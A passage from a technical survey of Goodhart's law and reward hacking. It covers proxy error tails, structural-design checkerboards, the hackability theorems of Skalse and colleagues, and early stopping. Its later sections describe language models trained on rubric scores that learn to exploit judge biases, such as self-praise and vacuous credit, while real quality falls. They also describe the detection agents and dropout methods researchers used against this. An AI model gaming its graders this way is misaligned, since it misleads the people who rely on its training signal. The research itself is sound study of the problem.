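In their other case, selection drives the expected goal to its minimum. The goal averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, and large errors occur mainly when the goal is close to 0. Options that score above 10 have an expected goal of about 0.01 with one setting of the error's tail, and about 0.001 with a lighter tail. This reverses the usual advice that light tails are safer, because in this model, the rarer large errors are, the closer the goal has to be to 0 before one occurs.

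All of these results treat optimisation as drawing options at random and keeping those with high scores. A training algorithm works somewhat differently, but changing the search method does not necessarily remove the problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that penalising a policy for drifting from a reference policy does not prevent the problem when errors are heavy-tailed.

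It is also unclear how often real errors have heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback loops produce them, and simulate a recommender whose users come to like whatever they have already seen. The score is calculated as if tastes drifted more slowly than they do. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the score and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest score got 986 points on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

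But the way El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate satisfaction helps to produce this gap. At each step, a perfect match with the user's taste earns 100,000 points, a miss of 0.01 earns about 9,000 and a miss of 0.1 earns 100, so a small mistake about tastes can lose nearly all the points. They say that the example is suggestive, not compelling evidence about real systems.

### Errors in a sum of fields

When several proxies are added together, their errors can cancel. If the college averages n trial lectures, each with independent luck, the variance of the error falls from 1 to 1/n. The expected ability then rises from half of the score to n/(n + 1) of it, which is 80% with four lectures and 90% with nine. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies to weaken Goodhart's law, but they leave the method to future research.

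Errors that the fields share do not cancel. If half of the variance of each lecture's error has a common source, such as a panel that likes confident speakers, the expected ability would be only two thirds of the score even with an unlimited number of lectures. Several AI judges that all give confident answers higher scores would produce the same problem.

Heavy-tailed errors limit the benefit of averaging in a different way. Suppose a score adds two fields with equal weights. The first field has a normal error with standard deviation 1, and the second has a power-law error that exceeds any x above 0.5 with probability (0.5/x)^2.5.

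| Size of error | Chance that the first field exceeds it | Chance that the second field exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 18% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 500 |

If an optimiser finds an option with a total error of more than 6, that error almost certainly comes mostly from the second field, even though the two fields look about equally reliable in everyday use. If both errors were normally distributed with the same spread, each would typically contribute about half.

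Lowering the weight on the second field delays its dominance but doesn't prevent it. With a tenth of the weight, its error must reach 60 to add 6 to the score. The chance of that is about 1 in 160,000, which is still thousands of times the chance of the first field adding 6. Averaging ten independent fields with the same power-law error makes a large error about 32 times as rare as in a single field, but the tail keeps its shape, so a longer search finds large errors again. These usually come from one field, and the other nine do little to offset them.

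The designer can instead change the tail of the error distribution. Capping the field limits how much any error can add to the score. Taking the logarithm of the field, as some concave scores do, turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, because multiplying the error by ten then adds only a fixed amount. However, both methods also compress real differences between options at the top of the scale.

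### Checkerboards in structural design

Engineers encountered a clear case of selected error when they began designing structures by computer. In topology optimisation, software calculates where a part such as a bracket should have material and where it should have holes. It divides the design area into small squares called finite elements and searches for the stiffest way to fill some of them within a limit on material. The results often contained checkerboard regions of alternating solid and empty squares.

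Díaz and Sigmund (1995) compared simulated checkerboards with evenly distributed material and found that the simulation gave the checkerboards artificially high stiffness. Jog and Haber (1996) reached a similar conclusion by a different route. The survey *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) reports that these two papers disproved some engineers' belief that the checkerboard pattern was an optimal microstructure.

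The simplest square elements track movement only at their four corners and interpolate everything in between. Two solid squares that meet only at a corner share a tracked point, and the simulation greatly overestimates the pattern's stiffness. The error is the same in every run, so averaging repeated simulations would not reduce it. It has little effect on ordinary layouts, which contain few such patterns, but becomes important when an optimiser searching for stiffness fills whole regions with them.

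One repair is to improve the measurement by using elements with eight or nine tracked points. These mostly prevent checkerboards but take much more computing time. Many programs also allow partly filled squares but discourage them by giving them less stiffness than their material would suggest. In those programs, the elements work only if this penalty is mild enough. Sigmund and Petersson cite an example in which the penalty could raise the density to a power of at most about 2.29.

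Other repairs restrict the search. A filter replaces the estimated benefit of adding material to a square with a weighted average that includes its neighbours, so the program can no longer gain by making adjacent squares sharply different. Sigmund and Petersson found that this was simple, needed little computation and worked very well, although in 1998 it had no mathematical proof. Bourdin (2001) justified it mathematically by building the filter into the equations for how the structure carries load. This version has a solution and gives consistent designs as the squares get smaller, and Bourdin explains in *Filters* that it produces exactly the same averaged benefits as the original method.

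A perimeter limit caps the total length of a design's outer edges and the edges of its holes. A checkerboard has a very large perimeter, so a sufficiently tight cap rules it out. By 1998 mathematicians had proved that the problem has a solution under this limit. But the cap still allows thin bars in places, and engineers have to find its value by experiment, since too tight a cap can leave no acceptable design. The usual way of measuring perimeter also contains an error that an optimiser can exploit. On a grid of squares, a diagonal edge becomes a staircase about 1.4 times as long as the true edge, so the limit biases designs towards edges parallel to the grid.

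Some software instead blurs the final picture until the checkerboard disappears. Sigmund and Petersson say that engineers should avoid this because it ignores the underlying problem. The optimiser has still chosen the design because its stiffness was overestimated.

Filters and perimeter limits also address a similar-looking problem that involves no measurement error. When Sigmund and Petersson divided one beam into 5,400 elements instead of 600, the program produced a much more intricate design with thinner parts. Replacing a few large holes with many small ones generally does make a structure stiffer for the same amount of material, so there is always a finer design that scores higher. More accurate elements cannot help, because the problem is that the score leaves out how hard the part is to manufacture. A filter that sets a minimum width for bars partly makes up for this omission.

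### The reverse Goodhart puzzle

In these structures, engineers could see that the errors were too favourable by comparing the simulation with a better one, but nobody has a better simulation of human values. Armstrong argues in *The reverse Goodhart problem* that without one, we need a reason to expect the errors to be harmful. For any true utility U and score S, there is a mirror-image goal, 2S − U, which differs from S by the same amount as U but in the opposite direction.

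*All I know is Goodhart* gives the example of a nail factory whose score counts straight pieces of metal. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Pieces of metal (score) | Nails (goal) | Mirror goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary production | 100 | 98 | 102 |
| Score maximised | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,000,000 |

Ordinary production is equally good evidence for both goals. Under the mirror goal, maximising the score gives even better results than the score indicates. If the designer considers every error as likely as its mirror image, the errors cancel on average, and the best policy is to maximise the score without restraint.

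This seems to contradict the case of the lecturers, whose luck was also symmetric but whose expected ability was only half of their score. The cases differ because the college knows how ability varies and that exceptional people are rare, so a very high score is itself evidence of luck. Armstrong's designer has no such knowledge about the goal. But even the college should choose the applicant with the highest score, so expecting disappointment is not by itself a reason to stop maximising.

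Commenters on the puzzle argue that the true goal and the mirror goal should not be treated alike. One takes GDP as the score and human flourishing as the true goal, which makes the mirror goal twice GDP minus flourishing. This commenter argues that nobody would expect GDP and flourishing to stay correlated in a world unlike any people have seen, whereas GDP and the mirror goal are related by definition. Another compares the mirror goal to drawing the bullseye after firing the rifle. Armstrong replies that the mirror goal is almost as easy to define as the true one, because the score is easy to define, and that something specific about human values must explain why people expect trouble.

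This problem does not arise for some natural goals. If the goal is average welfare and the score is the welfare of the worst-off person, the goal must be at least as high as the score. A commenter gives another example, in which the goal is x² + y and the score is x. As x grows, leaving y out of the score matters relatively less.

There is more reason for pessimism about maximising proxies when people value many things with diminishing returns and those things compete for resources, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about attributes the proxy leaves out. Armstrong says the problem would be much less severe if the designer scored outcomes mainly by whichever variable was lowest.

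He also shows how a designer might use this pessimism. Suppose an ordinary policy scores 10, an ambitious one 20 and an extreme one 100. The first two scores are accurate, but the extreme policy's true value is either 5 or 195, with equal probability. Its expected value is 100, so the agent chooses it. Now suppose the designer tells the agent that the policy with the highest score is worse for the goal than the ordinary one. The extreme policy's true value must then be 5, so the agent chooses the ambitious policy.

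A commenter objects that an agent with many options would choose a different extreme policy. If another extreme policy scores 99, the added fact about the first policy does not apply to it, so the agent has no reason to avoid it unless the designer also knows that the two policies have similar errors.

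## When a proxy can be maximised safely

A designer would not have to guess which errors an optimiser will find if raising the proxy could never make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy has this property. They express the goal as a true reward function. Let J(π) be the total true reward that a policy π earns on average, and P(π) the total proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

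P(π′) > P(π) but J(π′) < J(π)

and unhackable if no such pair exists. It makes no difference whether training would ever lead from π to π′. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict definition because training is hard to predict and sometimes jumps suddenly to a new kind of behaviour.

### Cleaning three rooms

In the paper's main example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each room it cleans adds that room's value to the total. The table lists the rooms in that order.

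| True values | Proxy values | Is there a pair in the wrong order? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone beats the bedroom and kitchen by 1 to 0, but is truly worth 1 to their 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom beat the kitchen by 2 to 1, but are truly worth 2.5 to its 3 |

The first two proxies leave rooms out. When all rooms are equally valuable, a designer can safely leave out one room but not two. Any rise in the proxy means that the robot cleans at least one more scored room. If one room is left out, the worst the robot can do in exchange is stop cleaning that room, which leaves the true total unchanged. If two are left out, it can stop cleaning both while gaining only one scored room, which lowers the true total.

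The other two proxies count every room equally, whatever its value, so the worst case is a robot that gives up the kitchen to clean the attic and bedroom. This does no harm as long as the kitchen is worth no more than 2.5, the combined value of the attic and bedroom.

Small differences add up when there are more rooms. Suppose ten rooms are worth 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 1.9. A proxy that counts rooms gives the three least valuable rooms 3 points and the two most valuable 2 points, although the two have a higher true value (3.7 compared with 3.3). The proxy is therefore hackable, even though no room is worth twice as much as another.

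An unhackable proxy can still lead to a poor result, because the definition only rules out harm from changes that raise the proxy. Under the proxy in the table's first row, a robot that cleans the attic and bedroom gets the highest possible score whether or not it cleans the kitchen.

### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

So far the robot has either cleaned a room or left it alone. If it can also act at random, the proxy in the first row becomes hackable too. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 and has a true total of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine days out of ten, scores 0.9 but has a true total of 1.9.

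This happens with almost any pair of rewards, because expected reward is itself a weighted sum. Its fields are visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, and its weights are the rewards:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy does so, with later times discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that cleans the kitchen at the start and again two steps later has a count of 1 + 0.9² = 1.81 for that action. Doubling a count doubles its contribution to the total, whatever the other counts are.

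Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial if every policy earns the same total, and two rewards equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Their Theorem 1 applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and every small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent.

A short geometric argument shows why. We can draw the proxy and the true reward as arrows of length 1 in the space of visit counts, ignoring any differences that no policy can affect. If the angle θ between the arrows is not zero, a step equal to the proxy arrow minus the true arrow raises the proxy total by 1 − cos θ and lowers the true total by the same amount. At 10° that is only about 0.015, but any fall in the true total as the proxy total rises is enough to make the proxy hackable. The step can be shortened as much as necessary,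 so small adjustments to the policy are sufficient.

For the same reason, it does not help to consider only policies with close to the highest possible reward, or only nearly deterministic ones. Both sets still allow small changes to a policy in every direction.

Pass marks fail in a similar way. Suppose three places have true rewards of 10, 4 and 0, and a pass-mark proxy gives 1 to the first two and 0 to the third. Staying at the middle place earns a true reward of 4 and a proxy reward of 1. Tossing a coin between the best and worst places earns an average true reward of 5 and an average proxy reward of 0.5. Of these two options, maximising the proxy means staying at the middle place, even though its true reward is lower.

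Skalse and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a reward describing only a narrow task, such as cleaning, is a proxy for the wider range of things people value, and almost certainly a hackable one. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment.

### When the number of policies is finite

Safe proxies are easier to find if the optimiser can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as the deterministic ones in a small environment. Suppose the true values are again 1, 1.5 and 3, and the robot can only clean a room or leave it. The kitchen's proxy value can then be anything from 2.5 upwards without reversing any comparison. At 2.5, the kitchen ties with the attic and bedroom together, and below 2.5 it falls behind them. If the robot can act at random, the only safe value is exactly 3.

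Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 2 generalises this. For any finite set of policies and any true reward, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to that reward. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true reward gradually into its opposite and stop when the first pair of policies ties, before any pair has reversed order.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the theorem must also assume that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. Suppose three policies clean a single room never, half the time and always. Any reward ranks them in that order, in reverse, or all equal, so a reward that ties any two of them ties all three and is trivial. This exception is rare and easy to avoid.

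The theorem has limited practical use, because finding the proxy this way requires knowing the true reward. There may also be few proxies to choose from. In an environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that rewards could produce only 12 of the 24 possible orderings of the four deterministic policies. Any reward that tied three of the policies tied all four.

### The angle between proxy and goal

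Two rewards 1° apart are just as hackable as two 80° apart, but are much less likely to cause trouble. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses the angle between rewards to explain when training on a proxy starts to do harm.

The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat sides, and every corner is a deterministic policy. The proxy and the true reward each have a direction in which they rise fastest. Training roughly follows the proxy's direction as far as the solid allows. At first it can follow that direction exactly, and the true reward also rises if the two directions are less than 90° apart. When the path reaches a side of the solid, it has to turn and follow that side. The proxy then rises more slowly, and the true reward falls if the path is now more than 90° from the true reward's direction.

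In this two-dimensional example, both arrows have length 1. Training moves 10 units in a straight line, then hits a wall that turns it 70° to the left of its original direction. After another 10 units, a second wall turns it to 85° left of the original direction, and it moves 10 more units to the corner where the proxy is highest. The table gives the gains since the start for three possible directions of the true reward.

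| Position | Proxy | True reward 10° to the right | True reward 30° to the right | True reward 30° to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wall | 10.0 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Second wall | 13.4 | 11.6 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Final corner | 14.3 | 10.7 | 2.7 | 22.1 |

A small angle between the proxy and the true reward delays the fall in true reward and makes it milder. The side on which the true reward lies also matters, because the walls happen to push the path to the left, towards a goal on that side. Further training becomes riskier because each turn leaves the path less closely aligned with the proxy.

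Karwowski and colleagues generated many small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of states, to measure how common the rise and fall is. In each world, they drew two rewards at random, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies at a range of angles to the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, and small falls were much more common than large ones. In further tests, falls tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, when the agent had more actions, and when it gave more weight to future rewards. The number of states made no significant difference.

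The 19.3% figure is not an estimate for real projects, because designers do not choose their rewards at random. Their rewards may be closer to the goal than a random blend, but they may also repeatedly leave out the same hard-to-measure attributes.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop training. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. For a proxy arrow of length 1, training stops as soon as

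gain in proxy ÷ distance moved in visit counts < sin θ

Below this threshold, the angle between the path and the proxy is more than 90° − θ. If the true reward were θ away from the proxy, on the opposite side from the path, it would be more than 90° from the path, so following the path would reduce it.

In the example, the proxy gains 1 per unit on the first stretch, 0.34 on the second and 0.09 on the third. With a limit of 10°, the threshold is 0.17 and training stops at the second wall, which is where the true reward peaks if it lies 10° to the right. With a limit of 30°, the threshold is 0.5 and training stops at the first wall. That is the best place to stop if the true reward lies 30° to the right, but if it lies 30° to the left, stopping there loses 13.4 of a possible 22.1 points.

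If the proxy's gain per unit of distance only shrinks during training, the rule is guaranteed to pick the policy on the path with the best worst case across all true rewards within the angle θ. It prevented the fall in true reward in every simulation. But its caution also lost some true reward, on average from about 10% in random networks to 44% in grids with a cliff. Among the runs where the true reward would have fallen, a fitted line suggests that stopping early gives a net gain in true reward once the fall exceeds about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies, though individual runs vary widely.

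Someone also has to supply θ. If this limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, training stops sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by having experts judge a sample of behaviour. They also sketch a method that pauses training at the threshold, collects better information about the true reward, and then continues with a more accurate proxy.

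A designer who can measure the true reward from time to time could stop when it starts to fall, but may then miss a later, higher peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as the pressure on the proxy increases, so once it starts to fall it will not rise again. Those conditions do not always hold, since the true reward rises a second time in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's log-normal simulation.

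### Is hackability too strict?

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is "arguably too strict". Under it, a reward for washing dishes is hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. That policy has a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but no robot will come across it while learning to wash dishes. They also say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and true reward among all possible policies from the gap that a particular optimiser encounters and from the largest fall in true reward during training. A theorem about the first quantity gives little information about the other two.

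One way to relax the definition is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for a related problem, where an agent has the right reward but wrongly predicts the effects of its actions. It counts a reversal only if the two policies differ by more than a tolerance ε both in the predictions and in reality. Suppose each prediction misplaces at most 1% of the probability, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then no reversal of more than 1 point is possible as long as the agent looks no more than about 11 steps ahead.

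The same reasoning works for a wrong reward. If the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than 0.01 per step, their totals over 100 steps differ by at most 1, so the proxy can't favour one policy by more than 1 point while the true reward favours the other by more than 1 point. This guarantee requires the per-step limit to hold in every situation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) finds that in many realistic cases the two rewards can differ by any amount in some situations, often ones that nobody had in mind when designing the proxy.

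Laidlaw and colleagues start with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. The proxy is hackable if maximising it leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times. But self-driving cars that maximised it blocked the slip roads, so that motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from the base policy's −2,280 to −57,380. Unrestrained maximisation also did worse than the base policy in the four other environments they tested, including blood sugar control and the training of a language model.

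This definition matches ordinary usage better than the strict one, but its requirements are weak. If the starting point in the flat example is the base policy, the proxy is not hackable under any of the three true rewards, because all of them end above zero, even the one that falls from 8.7 to 2.7. Any positive correlation, however weak, is also enough for a reward to count as a proxy.

In return, the weaker definition allows useful guarantees. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method produces rewards that are not hackable in this sense. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a set of sufficiently correlated rewards instead of a single one.

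Laidlaw and colleagues themselves prove a lower limit on the true reward. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and a correlation of r between the two rewards,

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

where χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. A policy that keeps to a random half of what the base policy does has a χ² of 1, and one that keeps to a fifth has a χ² of 4. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the formula gives −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The same gain in the proxy is therefore more trustworthy when the policy has changed less to achieve it.

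The formula covers only policies that do nothing outside what the base policy sometimes does, and in some environments no policy can bring the limit above zero. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with a penalty based on the formula, the policies trained with the best settings beat the base policy in all five environments.

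## Checklist scores as rewards for language models

No program can check whether a language model has given good medical advice, so developers often train models on checklist scores. They write or generate a list of criteria, called a rubric, for each question. A second model judges which criteria an answer meets, and a weighted sum of the results becomes the reward. In 2026 several teams found that training on these scores can still make answers worse, although rubrics may seem safer than an ordinary reward model because anyone can read the criteria and their weights.

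### From checklist to reward

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. The table shows an invented checklist and how two answers do on it.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs medical help at once | 3 | met | not met |
| Asks how old the baby is | 3 | met | met |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | not met | met |
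| Recommends fluids | 1 | not met | met |
| Lists common causes | 1 | not met | met |
| **Score** | | **0.6** | **0.7** |

The judge model returns gₖ = 1 if the answer meets criterion k and gₖ = 0 if it does not. With weights wₖ, the reward is

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

which always lies between 0 and 1. Some checklists also list faults, and in one common version an answer earns those points by avoiding them. Training usually relies on GRPO, which reinforces answers that score above the average for their question. Here that would be the long answer, although it omits the most important advice.

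Real checklists are longer. RubricHub, a public collection of automatically generated checklists, has about 30 criteria per medical question. One question asks at what age children usually get a common elbow injury, and its checklist includes a criterion for using the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

### Credit for things the answer does not contain

A checklist score can mislead because the judge model marks criteria wrongly or because the checklist leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these problems separately. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions with RubricHub checklists. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers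 against the same criteria, so any difference in score came from the judging.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the model's newly earned credit on the criteria all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini just as much.

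On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, even though its training reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They show the model the checklist, let it write answers, and then measure the probability the same model assigns to those answers without the checklist. This probability rises while the model is learning what the checklist requires. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

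Most of the false credit came from three kinds of mistake, each making up about a third of the cases. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed something not stated in the answer, or gave credit for a related idea or topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both models.

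*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for credit given when the required content is missing altogether. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and whether this varies by region. The checklist requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

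To find out how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that could satisfy the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and kept the required content, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The judges' decisions seem to depend surprisingly little on the required content, although the test assumes that GPT-5.5 deleted all of it in the first case.

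A single false credit can make training reinforce an answer it should discourage. Suppose four answers score 0.50, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and 0.10 of the third answer's score is vacuous credit. The third answer is above the average of 0.54, so training reinforces it. With its correct score of 0.45, it would be below the new average of 0.51, and training would discourage it.

Fan and Yoon's remedy has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest counts, so scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 give a reward of 0.1. Their full method also rewrites vague criteria and adjusts weights during training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 10.3% on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hardest questions, compared with 7.2% after ordinary training and 4.2% before any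 training. In a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 13.0%, removing the evidence checks lowered the score by only 1.2 points, so much of the improvement had other causes. Each result comes from a single training run, with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

The stronger judges in these studies are proxies too. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well their judges agreed with medical and science experts, on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-4o-mini about 75, and GPT-OSS-120B about 80. Since GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the credit that it gave in its runs and the panel rejected may have been deserved.

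### Better with the checklist, worse without it

Even a perfect judge can reward only what the checklist mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the checklists, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The next table gives the panel's average ratings without the checklists, on a scale from 1 to 7.

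| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The answers almost tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and contained more incorrect claims.

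Mahmoud and colleagues think the content of the checklists explains this. They sorted nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular style, while 8.6% of the weight rewarded answers for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is fairly easy, but listing every way it could be wrong, bloated or off topic is much harder. During training, the model's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the criteria for including something and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the others. This fits the theory of omitted attributes, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by training on a more balanced checklist.

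Even without the checklists, the panel had instructions to rate each quality in the table and to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The second instruction favours the original model's shorter answers. A judge with different instructions might have found a smaller decline, though the lower rating for correctness would still be a concern.

Developers can look for gaps in a checklist before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checklist that tests only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In the paper's method, one model writes bad answers that still get full marks, another confirms that they are bad, and others revise the checklist and review the changes, for up to seven rounds. On pairs of answers in which people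 or benchmarks had already identified the better one, the repaired checklists favoured it 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for checklists that a model wrote in one attempt. However, the method can only repair gaps that the first model finds, and a model in training may find others.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when a model starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known biases. They added a 0.5 bonus to the judge's usual score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular layout, a blessing or self-praise. The bonus works like the spurious feature in the three-answer example, except that the researchers can track it separately.

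Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of the four features on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score fell or levelled off. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction task and the special layout in the health task. They suggest that the model rarely produced these features by chance, so training had little opportunity to reward them.

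The odds ratio in the table compares how often a feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

| Feature and task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings, health | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Certain words, health | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Certain words, instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
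| Layout, instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Self-praise, health | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

Within each task, the higher a feature's odds ratio, the sooner the model began to exploit it. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because training reinforces everything in a good answer, including features unrelated to its quality. The evidence comes from only six runs, but the same pattern appeared when they changed the size of the bonus.

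Exploiting the planted biases also lowered scores on separate tests. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. With a bonus for certain words, the score rose only to 44.4, and with a bonus for blessings, only to 43.2.

The last column of the table comes from a detection agent, a language model that searches training logs for signs of exploitation. It is given the questions, checklists, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what trick the model may have learned, counts how often the trick occurs and narrows down when it began. The best version's estimate was within 16 steps of the start in five of the six runs. It was 82 steps off in the run with the special layout, where the feature spread so gradually that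 the starting point is uncertain. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed the exploitation in three runs.

These runs were easier to diagnose than ordinary training because each had only one planted bias. All six contained exploitation, so the comparison does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The ordinary score also came from a language model, and the model in training could have exploited that judge's biases without affecting the measured gap.

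### Hiding criteria at random

A model gains most from a trick when the same criterion rewards it at every training step. So in *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out a random share of the criteria at each step and calculate the weighted sum from the rest. They score all answers to a question on the same shortened checklist, which keeps the scores comparable. They use the full checklist for all tests.

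The idea comes from a standard method that switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network cannot rely too much on any one of them. Suppose one answer leads the others by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both leads average 5 points. But the first lead is always either 0 or 10, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second has a standard deviation of about 1.6. Training therefore gets a less consistent signal from an answer that depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it explains their results.

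They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, scored answers to separate test questions. With no criteria hidden, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. The table shows how much hiding about half the criteria helped. The gap is GPT-4o-mini's score minus Claude's, and the first two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

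| 8-billion-parameter model | Gap between judges | Claude's score | Claude's highest score at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 40.3 | 28.2 | 31.2 |
| Medicine, half hidden | 38.4 | 30.1 | 31.5 |
| Science, all criteria | 37.2 | 50.4 | 67.5 |
| Science, half hidden | 29.5 | 57.4 | 69.8 |

The gap shrank by about 5% in medicine and 21% in science, so most of it remained. Hiding criteria mainly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, Claude's score still fell by 16.4 points, compared with 21.5 when all criteria were visible. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, well above the later average of 57.4 with half the criteria hidden. But hiding criteria costs almost nothing, while finding the peak requires regular checks by the expensive judge.

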